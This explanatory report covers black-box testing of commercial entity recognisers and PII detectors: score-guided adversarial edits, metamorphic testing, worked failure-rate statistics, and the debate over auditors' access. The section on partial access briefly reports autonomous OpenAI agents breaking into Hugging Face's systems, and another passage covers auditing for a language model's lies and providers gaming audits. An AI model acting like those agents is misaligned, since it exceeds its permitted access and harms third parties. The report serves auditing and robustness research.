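Amazon's recogniser is part of Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service from its cloud division, AWS. For plain text, it returns each entity's wording, start and end positions, one of nine types, and a score, according to AWS's *Entity*. In the sample response in AWS's *Entities*, "Seattle" is a location with a score of 0.95 and "today" is a date with a score of 0.97. Comprehend's separate PII detector also returns a position, a type and a score for each item, according to AWS's *PiiEntity*.

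Microsoft's recogniser is part of its Azure Language service. The company's guide, *How to use Named Entity Recognition (NER)*, gives a sample response that labels the word "Microsoft" an organisation, with a score of 0.97. Each entity also has a list of tags with their own scores, but these are mostly broader categories rather than competing labels. "Seattle", for example, is tagged as a city, a geopolitical entity and a location.

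| Output | Amazon Comprehend | Azure Language |
|---|---|---|
| Position and wording of each entity | Yes | Yes |
| Type | One of nine | The most specific type, with broader ones as tags |
| Confidence | One score per entity | One score per entity and one per tag |
| A second, competing type for the same words | No | Sometimes, if the customer allows overlaps |
| Scores for words outside the reported entities | No | No |
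| Model version in the sample response | No | Yes |

The 2021 test also included Google's Cloud Natural Language API. A score-guided search would work on this API only if it returns a comparable score with each entity, which a tester can check with one request.

Amazon and Microsoft still offer entity recognition. In *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, AWS (2026) announced that it would close topic modelling, event detection and prompt safety classification to new customers from April 30, 2026, and that Comprehend's other features remain available. Microsoft will retire Entity Linking, a related feature of Azure Language, in September 2028 and directs its users to the entity recogniser instead.

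People who use a product built on one of these services may see much less of the service's output than the company that pays for it. For example, if a company runs support transcripts through Comprehend and shares only the redacted text, its customers can see which words were removed but not the confidence scores.

### How far one score can guide a search

SeqAttack keeps an edit if it lowers the recogniser's confidence in the correct tags, even before any tag changes. A score for each entity allows a similar search. Suppose a service labels "Jordan" a location with a score of 0.90. After the tester changes a word elsewhere in the sentence, there are three possible results:

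| New output for "Jordan" | What the tester learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Location, 0.62 | The edit helped and is worth keeping | Which other label gained |
| Person, 0.70 | The label has changed, through an error or label shift | The remaining score for location |
| Nothing | The service no longer reports the name | How close the service came to reporting it |

The first row is the important one, because a tester with prediction-only access would see no change at all.

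The missing numbers matter more for Dirkson and colleagues' method of ranking words. Their formula uses the scores of both the old and new labels, before and after a word is deleted. In the second row, the service supplies only two of these four numbers. If the scores were probabilities of mutually exclusive labels, the tester could still bound the other two. Person could have had at most 0.10 before the change, and location could have at most 0.30 after it. With probabilities in place of logits, the formula would then give an importance of at least (0.90 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.10) = 1.2 and at most 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.6. That range is narrow enough to put the word near the top of the list.

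However, AWS defines the score only as its level of confidence in the accuracy of the detection, which may not be a probability of this kind. A single score also doesn't show how each token's probability changed. If the two words of "Mark Watney" had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the service could report their average (0.85), their product (0.72) or the lower of the two (0.80). If it reported the lower one, an edit that reduced the first word's probability from 0.9 to 0.81 wouldn't change the score.

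The scores don't help a tester look for cases where the service mistakes an ordinary word for a name. A word has no score until the service labels it as a name, so the tester can't see whether an ordinary word is getting closer to being mislabeled. For the same reason, the tester can't tell how close the service came to recognizing a name it missed.

Two of Microsoft's settings may reveal a little more. Microsoft's *Preview API changes* explains that an entity the service recognises as two different types can appear twice in the results. By default the service keeps only the longest match, but customers can allow overlaps. The second entry would show a competing label. In the PII detector, customers can also set the minimum confidence an item needs to appear in the output, a feature Microsoft made generally available in June 2026. A low minimum might keep a doubtful name in the output for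 longer during a search.

Customers of these services can therefore run more of the published attacks than the usual division into white-box and black-box suggests. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* that adversarial attacks on recognisers need the model's parameters, which makes them hard to use for testing commercial services. They cited SeqAttack and RockNER, but neither needs parameters. SeqAttack uses the model's scores, and anyone can run RockNER's finished sentences on any recogniser.

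### Three services on altered news stories

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that alters text according to fixed rules. Applying the rules doesn't require querying the model, so the test sentences are made in advance. Gui and colleagues applied four of the rules to the entities in CoNLL-2003 and ran the altered sentences through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They counted only people, places and organisations, because the services' other entity types don't match the dataset's.

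One rule misspells names, turning "Shanghai" into "Shenghai". Another substitutes names from outside a known vocabulary. A third spells out short forms, so "USTC" becomes "University of Science and Technology of China". The last replaces an entity with one from a different category. The table gives F1 before and after each change:

| Change to the entities | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
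| Misspelled | 70.2% → 66.0% | 62.4% → 50.9% | 83.4% → 78.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 69.7% → 56.3% | 59.1% → 48.5% | 82.7% → 60.2% |
| Lengthened | 69.7% → 57.6% | 59.1% → 53.4% | 82.7% → 52.5% |
| From another category | 69.7% → 33.0% | 59.1% → 28.3% | 82.7% → 43.4% |

Microsoft's service had by far the best score on the original text, but it scored below both others when names were longer. A buyer comparing only benchmark scores would not have expected this. Exact matching makes long names hard because a recogniser gets no credit for the Chinese university's name, for example, unless it includes all seven words.

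Amazon's and Microsoft's services lost 4 to 5 points on slight misspellings, while Google's lost 11.5, a little more than it lost on unfamiliar names. Gui and colleagues concluded that the services cope well with such errors, which is fair for Amazon's and Microsoft's but not for Google's.

The largest drops, in the last row, are also the least trustworthy. In the toolkit's example, "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai". If the answer key still expected the original type, a service that correctly called Shanghai a place would be marked wrong. Ten research models had F1 scores ranging from 44% to 73% on unfamiliar names, but all scored between 41% and 47% on names from another category. It would be surprising for such different models to do almost equally badly unless the answer key was part of the problem.

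This also affects the paper's main claim. Its abstract reports that BERT's performance fell by more than 50% on several tasks, including NER. Only one of the five NER rules in the paper's CoNLL-2003 comparison, the change of category, reduced BERT's F1 by that much. Unfamiliar names reduced it by about a quarter, from 91.4% to 68.7%.

Gui and colleagues also paid native speakers to rate samples of altered text. Average ratings for plausibility and grammar changed little under these four rules. But the raters didn't judge the entity labels, so their ratings can't rule out label shift.

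### Low scores without bad recognition

The services scored 59% to 83% on the original sentences, far below the research models' scores of about 91%. To find out why, Gui and colleagues read 100 of the samples the services got wrong. Google's service often reported names inside other names, which CoNLL-2003 doesn't label. Amazon's identified people accurately but confused places with organisations.

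Reporting nested names can lower a service's F1 sharply even when it misses no additional names. Suppose a text has 100 labelled names, and a service finds 90 of them and reports nothing else. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 95%. If it also reports 40 real names nested inside the others, its precision falls to 90/130, or 69%, and its F1 falls to 78%. The owner of a PII detector would not be harmed by this drop, because the software would black out the longer names anyway.

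Amazon's confusion of places and organisations may also come partly from different definitions. AWS currently counts governments and sports teams as organisations, and countries, cities and buildings as locations. In a sports report, "Chicago" can mean the team or the city, so two careful labelling schemes may label it differently. AWS's definition of a person includes groups of people, which another scheme might treat as organisations.

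The change in a service's score is therefore more informative than the score itself, because a mismatch that affects both versions of a sentence equally largely cancels out. Some mismatches affect one version more than the other. For example, spelling out "USTC" adds "China" inside the name, so a service that reports nested names can lose extra points on the altered sentence. This can't explain much of Google's result, since Google's service lost the fewest points on lengthened names.

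The test also can't rank the services against research models for robustness. On average, the research models lost 27 points on unfamiliar names and the services lost 16. But the research models had been trained on CoNLL-2003, so replacing its names took away an advantage that the services may never have had. Names that were new to models trained on its old Reuters stories may also have been familiar to the services, whose training data the tester can't inspect.

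### Comparing a service with itself

These problems come from using an answer key that doesn't fit the service, and making a new key for each service is slow. Metamorphic testing needs no key. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and looks for pairs of outputs that break this rule. For example, a calculator that gave different answers for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 would fail the test, even if the tester didn't know the sum.

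Yu and colleagues built a program called TIN that does this for entity recognisers. It first runs the recogniser on an ordinary sentence to find out which words the recogniser treats as entities. It then makes four kinds of changes:

| Change | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a verb or adjective outside the entities | "visited" → "toured" (invented) | The label of every entity found in both sentences |
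| Replace a noun phrase | "emergency care" → "medical care" | The label of every entity found in both sentences |
| Turn a statement into a question | "Twitter was the obvious solution" → "Was Twitter the obvious solution?" | All the entities and their labels |
| Shuffle entities of the same type | "Spotify, Apple Music, and Deezer" → "Apple Music, Spotify, and Deezer" | All the entities and their labels |

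The single-word replacements come from BERT, and the noun phrases from a tool called sense2vec. TIN checks the labels less strictly after these two changes because a replacement may be a name that wasn't in the original sentence.

Two filters remove poor sentences. The first rejects a replacement if the BERT embeddings of the old and new wording have a cosine similarity below 0.65. The second uses a language model to reject sentences that have become much less natural. If a remaining pair breaks the rule, TIN reports it as a suspicious issue. TIN needs only the predicted entities, so it works with prediction-only access.

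Yu and colleagues collected 3,223 sentences from BBC News and tested Azure's recogniser, an AWS recogniser and two open models from the Flair library. They call the AWS product SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and hosting models. But the nine entity types they list for it are the same as Comprehend's, so they probably tested Comprehend.

They then read 784 of the suspicious issues, normally 50 for each change and system, and found real errors in 702. The figures for the two commercial services were:

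| Change | Azure, real errors | AWS, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Noun phrase | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Statement to question | 49 of 50 | 45 of 48 |
| Shuffled entities | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| All | 186 of 200 (93.0%) | 185 of 198 (93.4%) |

For the two Flair models, 161 of 186 issues and 170 of 200 were real errors.

These percentages measure how reliable TIN's warnings are, not how often the services fail. A service with ten errors and one with ten thousand could both reach 93%, so the table gives no reason to prefer AWS to Azure.

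The edits didn't necessarily cause the errors either. Yu and colleagues counted an issue as real if the recogniser was wrong on at least one of the two sentences, which could be the original. Azure labelled Mekelle, the capital of Ethiopia's Tigray region, as a person in a sentence about restoring its electricity. If a small edit had led Azure to label Mekelle correctly, TIN would have reported the pair, and the issue would have counted as real. Including errors in the original sentences helps people who want to find the recogniser's mistakes, but it means that the 702 issues can't be counted as 702 successful attacks.

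Yu and colleagues sorted 468 errors from the four systems by kind. Wrong types made up 34%, wrong boundaries 29%, invented entities 20% and missed entities 17%. Some of the boundary errors would be harmless in a PII detector. For example, AWS split "Det Supt Rance", a police officer's rank and surname, into two people, but software that blacked out both parts would still hide the name.

TIN can completely miss the most serious errors for a PII detector. If a service overlooks a rare surname in both versions of a sentence, the two outputs agree and TIN reports no error. A metamorphic test like this can find thousands of errors without giving any estimate of recall.

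### A check on the attacks' success rates

Yu and colleagues also compared TIN with two attacks from SeqAttack, BERT-Attack and CLARE, using a BERT recogniser and the CoNLL-2003 test set. They read 50 reported errors from each SeqAttack attack. Only 12 from BERT-Attack and 14 from CLARE were real, compared with 171 of 178 from TIN. They rejected a reported error if both predictions were correct, or if the only wrong prediction was for a sentence that had become ungrammatical or hard to understand.

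This is some of the best available evidence on how much label shift and unnatural text inflate published success rates. Simoncini and Spanakis reported that BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of sentences. If only 24% of those successes were real errors in natural text, the success rate would be about 11%. This estimate is rough, because with 50 examples the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 37%, and the two teams may have used different models or settings.

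The comparison also favours TIN because it credits TIN with errors the model had already made on the original sentence, whereas an attack normally starts from a sentence the model gets right and has to cause the error. TIN's designers also judged the issues themselves, though two of them inspected the results separately before agreeing on a verdict. Independent judges who didn't know which method had produced each sentence would give stronger evidence.

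### Correcting a service from outside

TIN also tries to correct the errors it finds, again without access to the model. It first picks out the entities whose labels differ between the two sentences. For example, one recogniser labelled "BBC News Russian" an organisation in the original and a miscellaneous name after the edit. TIN then uses BERT to replace each word of the entity with similar words, and has the recogniser label each new version in the same sentence. For "BBC News", the alternatives included "CNN News" and "Fox News". TIN then chooses the label with the most support.

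The votes don't all have equal weight. Each one is worth

$$F=w\cdot p\cdot e^{2.5s}$$

where *p* is BERT's logit for the substitute word and *s* is the similarity between the new entity and the old one. The weight *w* is normally 1. It is 0.2 if the recogniser doesn't report the substitute as an entity, and TIN halves it if BERT replaced only part of a word.

Suppose TIN tries three substitutes for "Mekelle". The recogniser labels the first a location, with *p* = 8 and *s* = 0.8, which gives 59 points. It labels the second a person, with *p* = 6 and *s* = 0.6, which gives 27. It doesn't recognise the third, which has the same *p* and *s* as the first but gets only 12 points because unrecognised substitutes have a lower weight. The location label has the highest score, and in the actual test TIN did correct Mekelle to a location.

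The low weight for "not an entity" makes the method reluctant to remove a label, which suits a PII detector. Yu and colleagues checked the results by hand:

| Result | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious entities checked | 972 | 1,017 |
| Wrong before the repair | 474 | 498 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 325 | 275 |
| Correct labels made wrong | 85 | 63 |
| Wrong after the repair | 234 | 286 |

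The repair removed 50.6% of the errors for Azure and 42.6% for AWS. According to the paper's abstract, TIN corrected 1,056 of 1,877 errors across the four systems. It also turned 313 correct labels into errors, so the net reduction was 743, or about 40%.

These reductions apply only to the entities that TIN had marked as suspicious, about half of which were initially wrong. The method does not correct any consistent errors. It also needs an extra query for each substitute, which could be expensive for a company that processes millions of documents.

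The repair would probably defend against some attacks better than others. If an attacker uses a rare name, the substitutes may be more common and receive the right label. If the attacker has changed the surrounding words, each substitute appears in the same misleading sentence, and the recogniser may mislabel them all. Yu and colleagues didn't test the repair on deliberate attacks.

### Whose names commercial detectors miss

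Later work has focused on detectors of personally identifiable information (PII) and the people whose names they miss. Open tools such as Presidio and spaCy are easy to test, but there is less evidence about commercial tools. One commercial tool, PrivateAI, missed more than a quarter of the ambiguous names in a test by Pham and colleagues.

PrivateAI found 73% of the human names that resembled syndromes, 65% of those that resembled organisations and 61% of those that resembled bacteria. Everything it labelled as a human name was one, so it could probably apply that label more readily. Some misses may be harmless, however, because a name that it labelled as an organisation would count as a miss even if the software then removed it.

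Pham and colleagues also ran what amounts to a metamorphic test, putting each name into five similar texts and checking whether a detector gave the same answer each time. Every system was consistent for about 95% or more of the popular names, but most were consistent for at most 90% of the ambiguous ones. A person with an ambiguous name could therefore have it redacted in one document but left visible in another.

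The researchers then tested whether language models that companies might use to detect personally identifiable information could find real Reddit usernames made of ordinary words, such as "day-of-the-dog". GPT-5-mini found 37% of these usernames, compared with 87% of the usernames of 200 very active accounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the ordinary-word usernames and 82% of those from the active accounts, and 39% of the usernames it reported in the ordinary-word group were wrong.

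A second check by another model may not catch what the first one misses. Anthropic's Clio asks a Claude model to rate the privacy of its summaries from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and discards those below 3. Pham and colleagues gave this auditor summaries that had leaked an ambiguous or popular name. Summaries with popular names received an average of 1.4, while those with ambiguous names resembling minerals received 3.4, above the cut-off. This suggests that the auditor tends to miss the same kind of name as the summariser. The test used summaries of individual conversations, whereas Clio's auditor rates summaries of groups of conversations, so the result doesn't establish that such names reach Clio's final output.

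Confidence scores can add to this unevenness. AWS suggests filtering out entities with low scores to avoid incorrect detections. Yu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mishra, He and Belli in which some recognisers identified White names better, and with higher confidence, than Black names. If a commercial service has the same tendency, a customer who redacts only the names scored 0.8 or higher will leave a larger share of Black names exposed. Anyone using a recogniser to remove personal data should therefore measure how a threshold affects different groups of names before adopting it.

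### Results that no longer describe today's services

The Azure figures from 2021 and 2023 are out of date, so they can't show whether Azure still struggles with long names or mistakes Mekelle for a person. In March 2025, Microsoft increased the amount of surrounding text its recogniser and PII detector can use, and it released an improved recogniser the following month. It has also revised the PII detector several times, most recently in June 2026.

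The AWS figures are harder to date because Comprehend's sample response contains only the entities and a language code, while Azure's includes the model version. A customer whose Comprehend results differ from one year to another can't tell from such a response whether Amazon changed the model. Google's figures are five years old, and the nested names already made them hard to interpret. The PrivateAI result is a better guide to current products because it comes from a 2026 conference paper, but it covers only one tool and an unusual set of names.

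Services can also change during a test. Microsoft uses its latest model unless the customer requests a particular version, so a tester who wants to repeat an experiment should request one. Even then, other parts of the service may change. In February 2026, Microsoft changed how its PII detector validates phone numbers for all customers, without requiring them to change their requests.

Microsoft also offers its text PII detector as a container, a software package that customers can run on their own machines. A tester who keeps one copy can send it the same sentences months later and be more confident that any difference in the results comes from the test and not from an update. Running the container locally doesn't in itself give the tester access to gradients.

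## What can a tester conclude without access to the parameters?

A tester who can only send text to a service can prove that it has a particular weakness and estimate how often it fails on a particular kind of text. The tester usually cannot prove that the service has no weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters and whether an auditor needs access to a model's internals before vouching for it.

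### Average failures and worst cases

A tester can prove that a service has a weakness by showing that it labels "Jordan" correctly in one sentence but mislabels it after a small edit that leaves the correct label unchanged. Anyone with an account can check this. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see this as a major advantage of testing through queries, because there is no doubt about which system produced the error. A tester who has a gradient must still run the edited sentences, because the gradient only predicts which edits will cause errors.

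One failure doesn't show how common failures are, and "how common" can mean two things. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of edits a test allows for sentence *x*. Let *v*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if edit *a* causes a valid error, meaning one that isn't label shift, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

$$R_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[v(x,a)\big]\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)}v(x,a)\Big]$$

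The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and *D* is the rule that picks an edit, such as a random misspelling. The average rate is how often an edit picked by *D* causes an error. The worst-case rate is the share of sentences for which at least one allowed edit causes an error.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that this doesn't work for the worst case. A search tries only some of the allowed edits, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case rate and may be far below it. If a search fails, a stronger one might still succeed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that an upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate.

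A tester does not need a certificate if there are few enough allowed edits to try them all. This is often possible when the test allows only one synonym swap per sentence, but it soon becomes impractical with two or more.

Random tests, like fixed test sets, easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

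### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor selects 500 sentences that a service labels correctly and makes one altered version of each using a fixed rule. The service makes new errors in 60 of the altered sentences. Reviewers read these and find that in 12 of them the edit changed the correct label. That leaves 48 valid failures, or 9.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 12%:

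$$0.096\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.096\times0.904}{500}}=0.096\pm0.026$$

This estimates the average failure rate for one editing rule and one kind of text. The formula assumes that the sentences are independent. If the 500 sentences contained only 20 different names, a few difficult names could change the result a lot, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

The auditor then runs an adaptive search on the same 500 sentences, with 200 queries for each, or 100,000 in total. The search finds apparent errors in 300 sentences, but the reviewers reject 90 of them as label shift. The remaining 210 show that at least 42% of the 500 sentences have an allowed edit that causes an error. For similar sentences in general, the lower bound is about 38%, because the 500 were a sample and their rate could be higher by chance.

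The search may have stopped early on the 90 rejected sentences because it counted label shift as success. The auditor should use the unused queries to continue the search on those sentences, since any valid failure it finds will raise the lower bound.

The rates of 9.6% and 42% don't conflict, because they measure different things. If the search used the same kind of edit, a rate of 42% would suggest that the errors are concentrated in certain sentences. If each attempt instead had an independent 9.6% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed on every sentence.

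Finally, the auditor tests 300 random misspellings of names and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% for misspellings chosen this way. An attack could still succeed, because if a name has 2,000 possible misspellings, a 1% failure rate would mean that 20 of them cause an error. The test also provides no evidence about changes to the surrounding words.

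### Checking the strength of a search

Research on image classifiers shows that a failed search for adversarial examples can be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a method meant to protect classifiers from attack. A standard set of attacks succeeded on at most 52% of images from one dataset, while an attack designed for this defence succeeded on more than 85%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen other defences. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the original tests of thirteen defences had overestimated their robustness, even though guidelines for such tests already existed.

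*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to detect a weak search for attacks. The tester modifies the system so that it definitely has a weakness, then runs the search on the modified version. If the search can't find the planted weakness, its failure on the real system is little evidence that the real system is robust.

A customer could adapt this test to a hidden recogniser without any access to the model. A short program between the search and the service could delete a name from the results whenever a chosen synonym appears beside it. The synonym would be one that the search is allowed to use, so every sentence would have a known failure. A search that missed most of these planted failures would be too weak, though one that found them might still miss subtler failures.

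The tester should also plot the number of valid failures against the number of queries. If the search had found 170 failures after 100 queries per sentence and 210 after 200, it would probably find more with a larger budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the length of a search doesn't raise its success rate. They also recommend combining attacks sentence by sentence instead of reporting only the best attack's average. In the worked example, if 15 of the 48 failures from the prebuilt test were in sentences where the search found nothing, the combined lower bound would be 225 sentences, or 45%. The results can be combined this way only if both tests allow the same edits.

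### A procedure for testing a service

The problems in earlier tests suggest the following procedure:

1. Match the service's labels to those in the answer key. If the service calls a government an organisation and the key calls it a place, decide in advance which label to accept, or leave governments out.
2. Write down which edits the test allows and which errors count. For a PII detector, an exposed surname should count as a failure even if a wrong type doesn't.
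3. Run the unaltered sentences and report the results. Use only the sentences that the service gets right to measure new errors.
4. Ask two people to label each altered sentence that produced an error, without showing them the service's answer. Reject the sentence if the original labels no longer apply or if the reviewers can't agree.
5. Set the number of queries per sentence before starting, and report it beside the success rate.
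6. Save the date, region, settings and complete response for every query, along with the model version if the service provides it.
7. Report missed names, wrong types, wrong boundaries and invented entities separately. Break the results down by groups of names as well.

The fifth step matters because a fixed test set and a search produce different kinds of results. Li and colleagues note that for a fixed set, researchers usually report ordinary measures such as accuracy, while for an attack they report the success rate and the number of queries. Success rates aren't comparable if one attack used one query per sentence and another used 200.

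The seventh step can change the conclusion. The 48 failures in the worked example might consist of 9 missed names, 12 wrong boundaries, 21 wrong types and 6 invented entities. The owner of a PII detector would care most about the missed names, at 1.8% of sentences. Another service could have fewer failures in total but miss more names, which would make it a worse choice for detecting PII.

### Price and speed

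Queries are cheap. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* lists a price of $0.0001 per 100 characters, with a minimum charge of 300 characters, so a short sentence costs $0.0003 and the 100,000 queries in the worked example would cost about $30. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded the same price for Amazon in 2020 and 2022. At the 2022 prices it lists, the same queries would have cost $100 with Google and $300 with IBM.

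Human review costs much more. If two reviewers each spent two minutes on each of the 360 reported errors from the prebuilt test and the search, they would need 24 hours in total.

A tester could save money by sending several short sentences as one document, since Amazon charges for 300 characters even when a document is shorter. But a recogniser may use one sentence as context for the next, so an edit to one test sentence could change the labels in another.

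Rate limits affect a search more than a prebuilt test. For jobs that don't need an immediate answer, Comprehend accepts up to a million documents at once, according to AWS's *Guidelines and quotas*, so an auditor could send all 500 altered sentences together. In a search, the auditor needs each answer before choosing the next edit, which requires real-time requests. Comprehend limits these according to its spare capacity, so it's hard to predict how long a search will take. Amazon's recogniser for medical text allows customers 40 requests per second, enough to finish 100,000 in about 42 minutes. The auditor can also save time by searching many sentences in parallel.

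Before starting, a tester should check whether the service's terms limit automated testing, publishing results or using its outputs to train another model. A limit on training could prevent the tester from building a surrogate model. Invented names are safer than real customer records, because sending those records to the service could disclose personal data.

### A model that changes during the test

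Chen and colleagues' *HAPI* project sent the same texts to commercial services over several years. It covered six tasks, including entity recognition by Google, Amazon and IBM. More than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they evaluated changed in performance. On GMB, a collection of labelled texts, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that the accuracy of IBM's recogniser fell from 50% in March 2022 to 45% in August. (Their measure divides the number of labels that appear in both the output and the answer key by the number that appear in either, so it isn't the same as F1.)

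If a tester had run the original sentences in March and the altered ones in August, the five-point fall would have looked like the effect of the edits. The tester should send both versions at about the same time, and run a fixed set of unaltered sentences at the start and end of the experiment. If the answers to this control set change, the tester can't safely combine the results.

A model can change even when its average score barely moves. Amazon's sentiment service changed about 10% of its answers for one set of film reviews between evaluations, but its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point because updates had corrected some errors and introduced others. An entity recogniser could likewise keep the same F1 while missing different people's names.

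Providers announce some changes. AWS, for example, has reported improvements to the models underlying Comprehend and lists an added PII type in the service's update history. A new type can lower the measured score even if the model finds the same words as before, because the answer key may give those words an older label. This is another reason to save the complete responses, so the tester can rescore them with a corrected key.

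### The argument over auditors' access

Outside auditors often have no more access than a customer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often rely on queries, while a company's own staff may have full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that developers of the most advanced AI systems still decide what access outsiders get.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that query access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. They also can't examine a system's components separately. A developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. With gradients and internal values, auditors can run stronger attacks and study how errors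 arise. The paper adds that a weak audit can do harm if it leads the public to trust an unsafe system.

Cen and Alur, by contrast, argue that every auditor should have at least query access, which they say often strikes a good balance between thorough testing and protecting trade secrets and private data. A query-based test works on systems with different designs, and an auditor can easily repeat it after an update. But they agree that queries aren't always enough. For example, an auditor can't use them to learn whether developers followed good practices or what they intended. The two papers differ mainly over how much access should be normal.

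Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption that one side must disprove. Suppose a provider says that its recogniser fails on at most 5% of sentences altered by a certain rule. With 500 sentences and the usual 5% significance level, the result depends on who has the burden of proof:

| Valid failures out of 500 | If the auditor must disprove the claim | If the provider must prove it |
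|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | The claim stands | The provider succeeds |
| 17 to 33 | The claim stands | The provider fails |
| 34 or more | The auditor succeeds | The provider fails |

The 48 failures in the worked example would disprove the claim. With 20 failures, or 4%, the evidence would be too weak to prove or disprove it. Testing more sentences would narrow the range of inconclusive results, but access to the parameters would not do so directly.

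### Evidence on what access adds

Cen returned to the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), which simulated three kinds of audit. The team trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much of the model they could access.

One audit estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs. Estimating how often a recogniser misses names from each of two countries is a similar problem, so testing more sentences should help more than access to the model's internal values.

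In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the predicted class could do no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to internal values helped considerably. A provider could cheat similarly on a test of its recogniser, for example by sending known test sentences to a better model. An auditor can make this harder by mixing new sentences into ordinary documents and submitting them from a regular customer account.

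The third audit tried to detect when a language model was lying. On the type of lie used for training, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of internal values did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal values. Auditors did much worse on new types of lie, and more access sometimes made their results worse still. Greater access can therefore lead an auditor to learn clues that work only in the original test.

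None of these experiments searched for edits that cause errors, and the classifiers in the first two were very small. Goyal and colleagues' results support the distinction between estimating an average and checking for manipulation, but they don't show how many more failures an auditor would find with gradients.

### Secrecy and partial access

Providers have legitimate reasons to keep parameters secret, since a leak could give competitors a valuable model or help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues point out that providers may also want to hide poor performance or avoid legal liability. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

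A provider could give auditors more access without giving them a copy of the model. It could run the auditor's calculations on its own computers and return only the results. It could also give the auditor a stand-in model for developing the test, then run the finished test on the real one. For an entity recogniser, the auditor could develop a gradient-based search on the stand-in. The provider would then run the search on the real model and return only the altered sentences and predicted entities.

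Auditors could also work at the provider's offices under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under strict rules. But being on site doesn't guarantee useful access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could address only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

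A smaller step would be for providers to return more detailed outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access to log-probabilities and internal values as "grey-box", which falls between query-only and full access. If a recogniser returned the score of every label for every token, testers could run all the score-guided attacks. The recogniser would also be easier to copy, so a provider might offer these scores only to approved auditors.

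Laws requiring audits don't settle how much access an auditor of a recogniser should have. Cen and Alur list rules for particular uses of AI, such as New York City's annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and the EU's independent audits of very large online platforms. EU data protection law also requires organisations to assess the risks before beginning high-risk processing of personal data. A company planning to rely on a PII detector for such work could include outside test results in its assessment. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but lets them leave out trade secrets.

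### Which arguments apply to entity recognisers

The argument that gradients produce stronger attacks applies only partly to entity recognition. Casper and colleagues' clearest examples involve images, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly. They acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text and that some gradient-free attacks are competitive against language models. In the studies of entity recognisers, choosing words at random worked nearly as well as choosing them by gradient. Gradients also reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but this matters less when 100,000 queries cost $30.

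A PII detector may combine a neural network with fixed patterns, validation rules and a minimum confidence score. If it misses a phone number, a customer can't tell which part failed or whether a proposed correction will work for other numbers. Someone deciding whether to use the service mainly needs to know that the number was exposed, so an outside test is enough. The developer who has to fix the problem also needs to know why the detector missed it.

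Another argument for access to the parameters hardly applies to a recogniser that returns only entities. Auditors of a general language model may want to retrain it slightly to see whether dangerous abilities reappear, such as knowledge of how to commit crimes. A recogniser that can only label words cannot share such knowledge, although a general language model used as a recogniser might.

Information about how a provider built its recogniser could be more useful than the parameters. The instructions given to the people who labelled the training data would help an auditor decide whether "Chicago" should be labelled a team or a city. A description of the training data could reveal that it included a published test set or contained few Vietnamese names. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes studying each defence's source code for possible weaknesses before designing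 attacks. An auditor who knew a recogniser's labelling rules and training data could likewise choose test sentences that target possible weaknesses, then confirm any failures through the ordinary service.
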